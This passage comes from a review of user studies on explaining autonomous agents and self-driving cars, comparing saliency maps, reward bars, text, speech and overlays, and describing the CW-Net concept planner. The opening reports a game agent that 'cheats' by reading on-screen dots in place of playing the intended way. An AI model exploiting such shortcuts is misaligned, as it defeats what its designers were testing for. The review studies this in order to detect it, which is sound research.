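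Students first watched both agents without saliency maps, and 11 of the 31 correctly chose the honest agent as the one with the more robust strategy. After they watched the same videos with the maps, 18 did. The number who chose the cheat fell from 15 to 8, and the number who could not tell stayed at five. With the maps, 21 students identified the dots as the cheat's main source of information.

All the students watched the videos in the same order, and no group watched them twice without maps, so some of the change could come from seeing the videos a second time. The maps are still the most likely cause, because the students' comments referred to the dots. The case resembles the robotaxi that brakes for glare. Even with the dots marked, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the honest agent.

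Maps have helped less when people need to identify a strategy rather than a place. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger online experiment with three agents trained to play Pacman with different priorities. One was rewarded for points, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The 134 participants watched short video summaries and tried to work out each agent's strategy and which agent was better.

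The summaries differed in two ways. Some showed random moments, while others showed moments that mattered, chosen by a simple formula:

I(s) = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, second-best action).

Q is again the estimated future reward, so I(s) is large when any action other than the best would greatly reduce that reward. Half the participants also saw a green saliency map laid over the game.

Showing participants important moments instead of random ones helped them pick the better agent. Without maps, they picked correctly in an average of 2.1 of three comparisons, against 1.63 with random moments and 1.5 expected from guessing. Seeing important moments also helped them name the objects that mattered to each agent. Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve performance on either task, and it did not make people more satisfied. The maps may have helped people describe an agent's strategy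 in their own words, as the average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13, but this could be due to chance.

Participants' comments suggest why. The green patches moved with the video and were hard to follow. Some people in the pilot studies took widely spread patches as a sign that the agent was considering everything, when in fact it had not yet learned what was important. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned the maps. A sentence such as "the agent is watching only the area around Pacman" might have solved some of these problems with reading the maps, but Huber and colleagues did not try adding one.

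### Pictures that show a trade-off

A saliency map shows what an agent responded to, but not what it hoped to gain. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, therefore also tested reward bars, a chart that divides the agent's estimate of future reward into types:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where c runs over the types of reward. In their strategy game, a tank gained points by damaging enemies and lost points if it or its friends came to harm. Suppose attacking fort A promises 20 points for damage, 100 for destroying it and −30 for later harm to friends, a total of 90. Attacking fort B promises 25, 60 and −5, a total of 80. The totals show only that the agent prefers A. The bars show that it accepts more risk to its friends in return for a better chance of destroying a fort. (These numbers are invented.)

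This experiment, mentioned at the start of the report, had 124 participants. None had taken a course in artificial intelligence, and the researchers excluded computer science students. Participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 points in the game, they predicted which of four areas the agent would attack, then saw its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

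Only the combination significantly improved these descriptions compared with no explanation. This doesn't quite show that both are needed, because reward bars made a significant difference when Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Participants also learned different things from the two kinds of picture. Eight noticed that the agent gave too much weight to penalties for harming its friends, and all eight had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. This suggests that reward bars are more useful for finding a mistaken goal, and saliency maps for checking what the agent responds to.

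The prediction results were much less encouraging. No group got better at predicting over the 14 rounds. In three rounds, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. One person in the no-explanation group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and rejected this simple answer.

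They also took longer. In every round, their extra time exceeded the extra time for maps plus the extra time for bars. They ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined, although they had at least eight minutes per round. So two explanations can improve a person's general picture of an agent while making it harder to predict what it will do next. The fuller explanation might help a passenger deciding before a ride whether to trust the car, but it would not help the woman at the kerb, who has only a second or two.

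*Explaining Autonomous Drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar difficulty with COGLE, the planner for supply drones mentioned earlier, which combines written explanations with maps that highlight risks along the route. Users had to decide which of two drones was better for a mission. Explanations given after each decision did little to teach them to choose correctly by themselves. The researchers concluded that explanations would be better given before the decision, as help with the task at hand. This is closer to an operator's work, but it also makes a wrong explanation more likely to mislead the user.

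### How much the text should contain

Since long text did so badly against PolicyExplainer, it matters what a designer should cut. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, compared three ways of answering questions about an underwater vehicle. If an operator asked why it was spiralling upward, the system could give:

- several possible reasons in detail, such as "doing a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data";
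- only the most likely reason, also in detail;
- several possible reasons in brief, such as "doing a GPS fix" or "moving to a safe depth", each with a level of confidence.

The 21 participants all worked with such vehicles, and seven saw each version. They rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations improved their understanding. Those with several brief reasons scored highest, at 5.86, followed by those with several detailed reasons at 5.31 and those with a single detailed reason at 5.00.

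When new data changed which reason was most likely, the system seemed inconsistent to operators who had seen only one reason, but those who had seen both possibilities were less surprised. This is a good argument for briefly giving the alternatives whenever the reason is uncertain. It would apply to the robotaxi if its software could not determine whether the woman or the glare had caused the stop.

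However, the "mental model" scores in this study are ratings, and nobody tested whether the operators understood the vehicle better. People who already know the reasons behind a GPS fix may prefer not to read them again, but a non-expert might need the detail. The scores also conflict with the results for trust, which was highest when explanations gave several detailed reasons, though not significantly so.

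In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) tested understanding by having 21 people from robotics watch simulated missions at sea. Of these, 18 were familiar or very familiar with autonomous vehicles. Some explanations were captions stating the cause of an action, while others answered "what if" or "why not" questions that participants selected. Participants then answered three-option questions about the mission, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

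| Question about | Causal captions | "What if" answers | "Why not" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's internal state | 68% | 56% | 36% |
| Positions and surroundings | 47% | 77% | 78% |
| Reasons for its decisions | 100% | 55% | 76% |

The captions scored perfectly on reasons but poorly on positions. The other two columns are also text and scored well on positions, which complicates the explanation that sentences convey causes well and locations badly. The researchers suspect that the captions went by too quickly. The percentage for positions also seems to represent only 7 of 15 answers. A fair conclusion is that a moving caption is a bad way to tell an operator where things are.

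The same participants compared explanations from expert-written templates with others from language models, without knowing which was which. They chose a template 70% of the time and a language model's text 15% of the time, and otherwise liked all or none. Each comparison offered two templates and one model text, so random choices would favour templates 67% to 33%. Excluding the "all" and "none" answers, participants favoured templates 82% to 18%, so the preference is probably real but much smaller than it first appears.

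Neither study included a group with pictures and no text. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues came closer in *Keep Me in the Loop* (2018) by adding a chat window to the map and status table that operators of underwater vehicles already used. They report evidence that the chat can improve operators' awareness of a mission compared with graphics alone. But all 16 participants had the chat, so the evidence comes from correlations within one group. The participants also worked for the company that made the original display.

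### Many formats, little difference in performance

Silva and colleagues compared more formats than anyone else here, and their result should make designers cautious about choosing a format for its own sake. Each participant received one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The written kinds included a template that named the most relevant fact, and a counterfactual that described what would have to change to make another answer more likely. The others included a flowchart, a table of probabilities, and relevance scores for each feature.

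The type of explanation affected how people rated it. On a scale from 30 to 210, counterfactual text averaged 177, the template 170, the flowchart 164, no explanation 158 and the table of probabilities 145. But the researchers found no significant differences in correct answers, completion time, trust or willingness to follow the agent's advice.

One comparison nearly isolates the effect of words. One group saw a table of the probability of each answer, while another read a sentence giving the percentage of experts who had chosen each answer. The sentence scored 166, significantly higher than the table's 145. But mentioning experts makes the numbers seem more authoritative, so the wording may have mattered more than the format.

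The agent in this study gave advice on everyday questions about imaginary people; it did not drive or move. The researchers wrote all the explanations. With about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in performance. Participants could also rely on common sense, which a passenger may not be able to do when a car stops for no visible reason.

### Direct comparisons outside autonomous systems

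Few experiments on agents compare text alone, a picture alone and both. This comparison is more common for systems that predict or advise but do not act on their own. Those results apply to cars and robots only by analogy, since a person studying a prediction usually has time to read and is not sitting inside the system.

*Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) compared visual, textual and combined explanations of a model's predictions among experts and lay users. The lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well than the text. Adding text to the visual explanations improved their understanding without making the explanations harder to use. A follow-up study on health information with 262 participants found that adding text to a visual explanation helped more than adding a visual to text.

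Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, found much the same when people judged whether statements were credible. Written and spoken explanations worked better than graphics, and graphics worked better when combined with text or speech. For these tasks, explanations seem to rely mainly on words, with pictures as support. This is nearly the opposite of the PolicyExplainer result.

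But easily understood text may also be too persuasive. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 clinicians advice from an AI system on chest X-rays, accompanied by a written explanation, a saliency map or both. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding a saliency map reduced it.

The map may have helped because it prompted clinicians to look at the X-ray again. A sentence describing a shadow on the left lung sounds plausible whether or not the shadow exists, while a bright patch over healthy tissue invites doubt. How useful an explanation was also depended on its accuracy and on whether that matched the accuracy of the advice. An explanation works as a warning if it becomes visibly worse when the advice is wrong, but modern language models are very good at writing equally fluent explanations for right and wrong advice.

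A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with Silva and colleagues, who found that explanations made no difference to how often people followed wrong advice. Anyone can use common sense to check a conclusion about an imaginary person's shopping habits, but checking a claim about an X-ray takes skill and effort. A remote operator's position is more like that of the clinicians. The operator has the camera images but is short of time, and may be tempted to rely on the sentence instead of looking carefully at the street.

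### Why the results conflict

Differences in the quality of the text explain a large part of the disagreement. PolicyExplainer was compared with sentences that listed every condition, whereas the comparisons that favour text used explanations that people could read without giving up. In most of these experiments, the text and the picture also contained different information, so if the picture does better, researchers cannot tell whether the format or the content was responsible. To isolate the effect of format, an experiment would have to present the same facts in both versions of the car's screen, such as the person's location and the reason for stopping.

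The pictures differed just as much. Heat maps, charts of expected rewards and diagrams of conditions convey different information and require different skills to read. The poor results for saliency maps are therefore little evidence about how well a simple outline around a pedestrian would work. None of these experiments tested such an outline next to a short sentence, although a robotaxi would most plausibly use that combination.

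The participants' task also matters. A map helped people discover that an agent was cheating by reading dots on the screen, since they needed to know the location of the information it used. Reward bars were useful for working out what an agent tries to avoid, which depends on its goals. People could sometimes predict a simple next move without an explanation. In four of the 14 rounds that Anderson and colleagues ran, at least three quarters of the people with no explanation predicted correctly. Explaining every such move adds reading time and has little benefit.

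Expertise can also change the ranking of formats. Lay users and experts differed strongly in the study by Szymanski and colleagues, and professionals who liked terse reasons already knew most of what the longer version contained. Choosing a passenger's display by asking robotics engineers which one they prefer would be risky. Asking passengers only for their preference is also risky, because lay users have chosen the format they understood less well.

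### Follow-up questions

If the best explanation depends on what a person already knows, letting people ask questions should help. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested this in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* with 120 participants from many disciplines, none of whom had taken part in research on explainable artificial intelligence. This experiment, too, used a system that classifies photographs rather than one that acts.

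Participants had to choose the most accurate of three neural networks. The networks gave identical answers for the five images shown, so the only clues were pictures marking the regions that had influenced each answer. For instance, a network that recognised a dog from the animal's own features would be a better choice than one that recognised it from the grass. Participants first tried the task with the pictures and rated how well they understood the pictures.

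Half the participants then read about the explanations on their own for 15 minutes. The other half discussed them in a text chat with what they believed was an AI system, though a human expert wrote the replies. Afterwards, everyone repeated the task and the ratings. The conversations significantly improved participants' choice of network and their ratings of understanding, acceptance and trust. Reading improved none of these and made participants less accepting of the explanations.

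This experiment is unusually good evidence that words can help people use a picture, because it includes a task with a right answer and a comparison group that spent time on the same material. It also suggests that more text is not enough, since the readers had plenty of text but no answer to their particular misunderstanding.

The experiment does not show that a chatbot would do as well as the experts, who knew how the pictures worked and could recognise a confused question. A language model with access to the policy could probably do much of this today, but a conversation with a passenger would have to be much shorter.

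Few of these experiments tested language models on lay people. Most of the text came from templates, researchers or human experts. Gavriilidis and colleagues used small language models trained on explanations written by GPT-3.5, but nearly all their participants knew the field. The rescue-game study used GPT-4 and university students. None of the experiments used a model released in 2026. Newer models could easily avoid the run-on sentences that made the text compared with PolicyExplainer so tiring, so comparisons of text and pictures might now have different results. Newer models might also make the clinicians' problem worse, because errors in an explanation are harder to catch when it is better written.

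## Driving simulator and online studies of drivers and passengers

People in a driving simulator have to understand a message while the car brakes or turns, whereas in most laboratory tasks they can take their time over an explanation. The simulator may also make them feel some of the alarm that a real passenger would.

How much participants feel depends on the equipment. One of the simulators described below has a full car cabin that moves with the track, wind effects and a screen that wraps three quarters of the way round the driver. Another is half a Ford Mustang that stays still and uses a braking sound to suggest slowing down. A third is an arcade seat with a virtual reality headset. Online participants watch short videos and have to imagine being in the car.

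Participants in these studies did not risk injury, so their reports of fear and trust may not carry over to a real road. Most sessions lasted an hour or less, too short to show whether people get used to explanations, stop listening to them or switch them off.

It also matters whether the participant is driving, because for a passenger the main risks of a message are confusion, annoyance and fear.

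### What the car is doing, or why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested what a partly automated car should tell its driver. In the half-Mustang simulator, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course that took about half an hour. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalking pedestrian. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

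Students who heard only what the car was doing drove over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Hearing the reason made no difference for students who did not hear the action. The researchers suggest that hearing "Car is braking" makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, so they pay less attention even to steering. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

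The result is also less certain than its frequent citation suggests. Koo and colleagues measured driving in six ways, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed significantly. If six independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

By contrast, the researchers report that the student drivers felt worst with the full message and best with the reason alone. The published scores seem to contradict this, because a higher score supposedly means better feelings, yet the full message scored higher (15.57, against 11.75). But these numbers are too large to be averages of ratings from 1 to 10. They are probably totals for "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated", in which case a higher score means worse feelings and the researchers' conclusion is right.

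Drivers preferred the reason alone ("Obstacle ahead"), but the road-edge errors give carmakers some reason to choose the full message. Koo and colleagues recommend the full message for critical situations and the reason alone for others. The case for the full message is weaker for robotaxi passengers because they don't steer.

### Why not, and what if

Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues compared more types of explanation in *Why Not Explain?* (2021). They asked 101 people to imagine being passengers in a self-driving car and showed each of them driving scenes with one type of explanation. Participants then took a quiz of 30 four-option questions, so guessing would give 7.5 correct answers on average. They had to identify who had broken a road rule, predict the car's next action and choose the statement that best fitted a scene. Some of the road signs were invented, which made it harder to rely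 on driving experience.

The examples below are invented but follow the researchers' templates.

| Type | Example | Quiz score (of 30) | Rating of explanations (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | We are stopping. | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| Why | We are stopping because an ambulance is coming and has right of way. | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | We can't turn left because an ambulance is coming and has right of way. | 20.2 | 3.34 |
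| What if | If we turn left, we will block the ambulance. | 15.5 | 3.25 |

People rated "why" explanations highest but scored best on the quiz with "why not" explanations. The difference in overall quiz scores between these two groups could be due to chance, though it was significant for scenes with emergency vehicles. The content of the explanations may matter more than their form, because some "why not" templates also stated the relevant road rule with extra emphasis.

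Participants' opinions of self-driving cars mostly became less favourable, and the change had almost no correlation with their understanding, as measured by quiz scores. Some of the scenes ended in collisions, so a fall in trust was reasonable.

The poor score for "what if" seems to conflict with earlier research on counterfactuals. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) cites studies in which counterfactual explanations of automated decisions satisfied people more than mechanistic ones and helped them predict what the system would do. But those explanations described how a different situation would have changed the decision. For example, "If she steps back, we will drive on" helps the robotaxi's passenger know what to expect. "If we drive on, we may hit her" describes the result of a different action, which the passenger probably already knew.

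### Vague wording and visible mistakes

A more detailed explanation is more useful if it is right, but it also gives the passenger more to check. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *A transparency paradox?* with 39 people in virtual reality. Each person took three automated rides of about four minutes and heard explanations generated from templates.

On one ride the wording was vague. Every moving thing except a pedestrian was called a "vehicle", pedestrians were "road users", and a red light was a "traffic sign". The other two rides used specific wording, which revealed what the car had misidentified. On one of them, one of the 22 explanations was wrong, with a car described as a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong, including one in which a green light was described as switched off. The car drove correctly on all three rides. Participants could press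 a button whenever the car's explanation or decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average per ride | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The researchers had expected passengers to feel safer with vague wording, because it hid the car's mistakes. With only one harmless mistake to hide, the wording made no measurable difference to how safe they felt. Some passengers found the vague explanations unintelligible or badly timed, and one wanted the car to mention the traffic light and its colour. Another felt that the general words showed "a better understanding of the surroundings", because they were correct.

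When half the specific explanations were wrong, 25 of the 39 participants described them as implausible. Anxiety was significantly higher on this ride than on either of the others. One person wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking that the car was making the right decisions.

This result is awkward for anyone who favours openness. Because the mistakes never affected the driving, a car that misidentified half of what it saw could have sounded just like an accurate one by using the vague wording. Its passengers would probably have stayed calm, but their calm would be justified only if the mistakes were always harmless, which a passenger cannot know. An operator or engineer needs the specific wording because it reveals the fault.

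The experiment cannot show whether any of these explanations was better than silence, because it had no silent ride. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, an earlier report on the same 39 people, that they left one out because previous research had already shown that explanations help, even placebo explanations with no useful content. But the placebo result is a reason to include a silent ride, since a placebo effect could account for much of what passengers report.

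Explanations were also unusually frequent on these rides, with 22 in 256 seconds, or about one every 12 seconds. At that rate, a commuter who spent 40 minutes daily in such a car would hear about 200 a day. A few participants found the explanations repetitive after four minutes.

### Speech, or a line on the road

The only experiment here that varied the format is about learning to drive on a race track. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, put 41 licensed drivers with no racing experience into the moving simulator. Participants drove the track, watched an automated car drive four laps, and then drove again. During two of the four laps, the car explained where it was going ("what") and, for some groups, the reason ("why"):

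- One group heard no explanations.
- Another heard only where the car was going, as in "Move the car to the left edge of the track."
- Another heard this and also the reason, for example that moving left would widen the next turn and preserve momentum.
- The last group heard the same reasons but saw the car's path as a green line projected on the track.

The main measure was how closely people followed the racing line, the quickest path round the track. The group with spoken directions alone and the group with the green line both improved significantly compared with the group that had no explanations, but the group that heard both directions and reasons did not. However, those who heard only directions improved less in top speed and acceleration than the group without explanations.

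In interviews, people who had heard everything found the amount of information overwhelming. Those given spoken directions had to guess exactly where "the left edge" was, and many asked for a line. The group that had the line was much more satisfied. This fits the idea of using pictures to show locations and speech to give reasons.

These results alone do not establish that the line works better than speech for everything. Each group had only 10 or 11 people, and the researchers compared each with the group that had no explanations, rather than comparing the line directly with speech. Average mental load was lowest with the line (11.9) and highest with speech for everything (14.2), but these differences were not significant. No group saw the line without hearing reasons, so its separate contribution is unknown. Participants were also watching rather than driving when they received the explanations,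 so the explanations did not compete with driving for their attention.

Trust in the coach, and in self-driving cars generally, rose after the session but did not differ significantly between groups. Of all participants, 90% agreed that the coach was helpful. Only about four did not, so at least six of the ten people who received no explanations must have agreed. Watching a car drive well may be enough to give people a favourable opinion.

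People's requests for information were also a poor guide to how much they could use. Every group, including the people who felt overwhelmed, wanted some further type of explanation. Many wanted the same information in a form that took less effort, not necessarily more words.

### Marking what the car has detected

A green line shows where a car will go. Other researchers have used augmented reality, which overlays graphics on a view of the real scene, to show what the car has detected. Omeiza and colleagues describe several such studies by Colley and colleagues and one by Jansen and colleagues, all based on videos of automated driving. Some overlays coloured the scene by type of object, while others marked pedestrians and showed their predicted movements. The researchers wanted to draw attention to risky road users, and they examined effects on trust, awareness of the situation and mental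 load.

An overlay can expose mistakes, just as specific wording can. Participants in the study by Jansen and colleagues were sceptical of the software's ability to detect objects and predict movements after they saw how it performed in challenging scenes. If the software was unreliable in those scenes, they learned something useful.

Colouring every detected object does not show the passenger which one made the car stop. Adding a sentence that names the object, or outlining only that object, could do so, but these overlay studies are not evidence that either works.

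A display can also show how certain the car is. Omeiza and colleagues cite two experiments by Kunze and colleagues that tested such displays with people supervising an automated car. One used an animated heartbeat, which helped people adjust their trust and made them more aware of the situation. The other used a display in peripheral vision, which reduced mental workload and helped people take over control more effectively. Neither display explained the car's actions, but a supervisor may need a prompt to pay attention more than an explanation.

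### The same driving with a wrong explanation

Omeiza and colleagues changed the route along with the explanations. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, kept the driving identical. They made simulated videos of a car handling situations such as roadworks, a burst tyre or a pedestrian in the road. Each video had three versions that differed only in the explanation, which participants both read on the dashboard and heard. For a car braking for a pedestrian, the versions were:

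- correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The 232 online participants each saw nine situations in all three versions. After every video, they rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it in that situation or take control.

| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
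|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All these differences were significant. Errors in both parts cut how often people chose to rely on the car by more than half, from an already low level. They also lowered people's opinion of the driving, although the driving had not changed. If the stated action would have caused a crash, as when the car announced a turn into traffic, confidence in the driving fell by almost half a point more.

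Kaufman and colleagues were surprised by the loss of confidence in the driving, but a passenger who hears a pedestrian described as a cyclist has some reason to wonder what else the car has got wrong. If a separate program generated the explanation, though, the driving software may have identified the pedestrian correctly. The researchers suggest separate indicators to reassure riders that the car can still drive when its explanation is wrong, but they add that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

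The size of the effect may be partly due to the design, because people saw the correct version and both faulty ones, which made the errors easy to notice. Afterwards, they rated the accuracy of explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability, but Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have drawn attention to accuracy. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars did not change significantly over the session, so the errors seem to have mostly hurt people's opinions of the particular car on the screen. The study again had no version without explanations, so it does not show that a correct explanation is better than none.

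More importantly, anyone with basic driving knowledge could see these errors, unlike the errors in the X-ray explanations that clinicians over-relied on. The experiment gives no evidence that people would feel less comfortable with the robotaxi, or rely on it less, if it said it had stopped for the woman at the kerb when it had really stopped for glare. People react badly to implausible explanations, so a company has a much stronger incentive to fix errors they can see than errors they can't.

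### When people want an explanation

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, studied whether people want an explanation at all. They showed 18 people 38 short clips filmed from cars, without explanations, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation would be. The average rating per clip ranged from 2.27 to 8.22.

People disagreed widely about most clips. The average standard deviation was 2.97, so two people could easily be three or four points apart on the same scene. They agreed most about a sudden brake and least about a car gradually speeding up. The researchers conclude that people tend to agree about near-crashes and disagree about ordinary driving. This is likely, but they based it on only those two clips.

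The kind of scene alone did little to predict the ratings. Ratings were higher for near-crashes, but the correlation was only 0.18, which explains about 3% of the variation. For scenes with pedestrians, the correlation was 0.02. Whether something unexpected happens seems to matter more than whether a pedestrian is present. The robotaxi's stop in the middle of the block needs an explanation, but a stop at a busy crossing may not.

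On average, drivers the researchers classed as aggressive gave ratings 18% lower than those classed as cautious. Shen and colleagues also trained a network to decide from four seconds of video whether an explanation was needed. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.63 and 0.68, depending on the threshold for counting an explanation as necessary. Random guessing scored between 0.54 and 0.58, so the network was not yet good enough to decide when a car should give an explanation.

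Researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations increase trust only if people receive them before the car acts, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. A car can easily explain a detour round a traffic jam in advance, but it may not have time to do so in an emergency, when people most agree that they want an explanation.

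Later research also supports giving explanations selectively. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, cite evidence that drivers prefer explanations only in critical conditions. They also cite Avetisyan and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations of what detected objects meant for the car's behaviour produced the highest trust but increased mental workload.

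Rakotonirainy and colleagues argue that whether a car explains its actions should depend on what the person has already seen. When a car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation is redundant and may distract if the driver is already watching the pedestrian, but it could prevent an accident if the driver has missed them. They propose using eye tracking to tell these cases apart, although a person can look at something without understanding it.

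Surveys are likely to miss inattentive drivers' need for explanations. Shen and colleagues found that people who had paid more attention to a clip rated an explanation as slightly more necessary (a correlation of 0.19). Drivers who have not noticed a pedestrian may benefit most from an explanation but be the least likely to request one, because they do not know there is anything to ask about.

### Text from language models

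In all the experiments described here, people or templates supplied the words. In 2026, Braoui and colleagues used a language model to explain a simulated taxi's driving, but their study had no passengers. Rakotonirainy and colleagues also want a language model to write the explanations, guided by patterns from human explanations and by research on how people process sentences. The model would use simple, familiar structures and avoid sentences that readers are likely to misread at first. To find out what the explanations should contain, they are analysing how 37 experienced drivers, some of them instructors, put their reasoning into words. They have not yet tested the resulting templates on passengers.

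Such a test should vary the amount of detail, because a language model can easily add more than a template would. "Waiting for a woman with a suitcase on the right" contains three details that a passenger can check. If a model gets each detail right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, all three will be right about 91% of the time (0.97³). "Waiting for someone to cross" leaves those details out. If a model used the general wording whenever it was unsure, the passenger would hear fewer harmless mistakes, but wouldn't know that the car was having trouble identifying what was in front of it.

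## Road tests and systems in everyday use

On a real road, passengers feel the car brake and know that a mistake could hurt someone. Road tests are especially important for blind and low-vision passengers because, as *Designing for Dignity while Driving* points out, most simulators are built around vision and reproduce sound, motion and smell poorly. Researchers have somewhat less control on the road, since they cannot have the same pedestrian step out in front of every participant. Many also use a hidden human driver, so the explanations describe a person's decisions rather than those of driving software.

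Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional avoided the hidden driver by explaining the decisions of a real planner, the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses its path. Their 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues), describes the method, called the Concept-Wrapper Network or CW-Net. *Nature* published the paper in September 2026, but the study figures below come from the preprint.

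### How CW-Net works

A planner of this kind turns data from cameras and laser sensors into an internal summary of the car's surroundings and then outputs a path. The last step in Motional's experimental planner was a reward layer, which used this summary to score possible paths so that the car could take the best one. An engineer could see that stopping had scored higher than driving on, but not why, because the summary was a list of unlabeled numbers.

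CW-Net replaces the reward layer with two parts:

1. A concept classifier estimates from the internal summary how likely it is that each concept on a fixed list applies. The concepts have names such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
2. A new reward layer calculates the scores from these estimates.

In simplified notation, the original planner computes

r = R(z),

where z is the internal summary for a path, R is the reward layer and r is the score. With CW-Net, this becomes

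r = R′(C(z)),

where C is the concept classifier and R′ is the new reward layer. Since R′ receives only the output of C, nothing in the summary can affect the score without first changing at least one concept estimate. This is why the researchers call the explanations causally faithful.

Suppose the robotaxi's planner used only two concepts, "close to pedestrian" and "making progress", and scored each path by multiplying progress by 10 and subtracting 20 times the pedestrian estimate. (The concepts, weights and estimates are invented.)

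| Path | Close to pedestrian | Making progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.9 | 1 | 10 − 18 = −8 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The car stops because stopping scores −2 and driving on scores −8. If an engineer lowered the pedestrian estimate to 0.2 for driving on, that path would score 10 − 4 = 6 and the car would drive on. This change shows that the car stopped because of the estimate, and the engineer can test it without editing any camera images.

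MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that the car would drive about as well as before. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports a difference in driving capability of less than 1% in a comparison with leading driving algorithms. Tomov works for Motional and co-wrote the paper.

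The decision tree in the rescue-game study also imitated an agent, but that agent kept making its own decisions, so the tree could be wrong about them. CW-Net makes the driving decisions in place of the original planner. If the two differ, the car drives differently, but the explanation still applies to the planner that is driving.

### A real cause with the wrong name

The guarantee covers only the step from the concept estimate to the decision, not how the system forms that estimate from the street scene. If glare from the van's door raised the robotaxi's estimate for "close to pedestrian", that estimate would really cause the stop, and the display would name a pedestrian. An engineer would still have to remove the woman from the recording to find out whether the estimate depended on her.

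This is a practical concern because the concept classifier's precision in the preprint is only 23%, meaning that fewer than a quarter of the concepts it reported matched the labels.

Precision is low partly because the concepts are rare. Suppose a concept applies in 100 of 10,000 moments. A classifier that detects it in 90 of those moments and raises a false alarm in 3% of the others will produce 297 false alarms. Only 90 of its 387 reports will be correct, a precision of about 23%. The classifier is still right about most moments, but that would not reassure a passenger, who sees only the reports and would find most of them wrong.

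A false report can be the most useful kind for an engineer, because it may show what the planner is reacting to. A passenger would probably read the same words as a description of the street. In the simulator and video studies, people became more anxious or less willing to rely on a car when its explanations were visibly wrong, even though the driving was fine. To show CW-Net's output to riders, a company would need a more precise classifier or a display that made clear the words describe the planner's estimate.

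If the list of concepts leaves out glare, the term cannot appear on the display, just as Hayes and Shah's templates are limited to their predicates. Glare can then affect the decision only through a concept with a different name.

### A traffic cone, a cyclist and some parked vehicles

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional test car with an experienced safety driver, who could take control. The dashboard showed short phrases with percentages beside a map of the objects the car had detected. They tested it on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with an older experimental planner that had known weaknesses.

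In one case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed it, but the car still stopped. According to the display, the car was approaching a stopped vehicle, but there was none. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's training data.

Removing the cone was enough to rule it out, with or without an explanation, but the display helped the team decide what to investigate next. Without the display, they might have gone on to test the road markings, the kerb or the light, one at a time.

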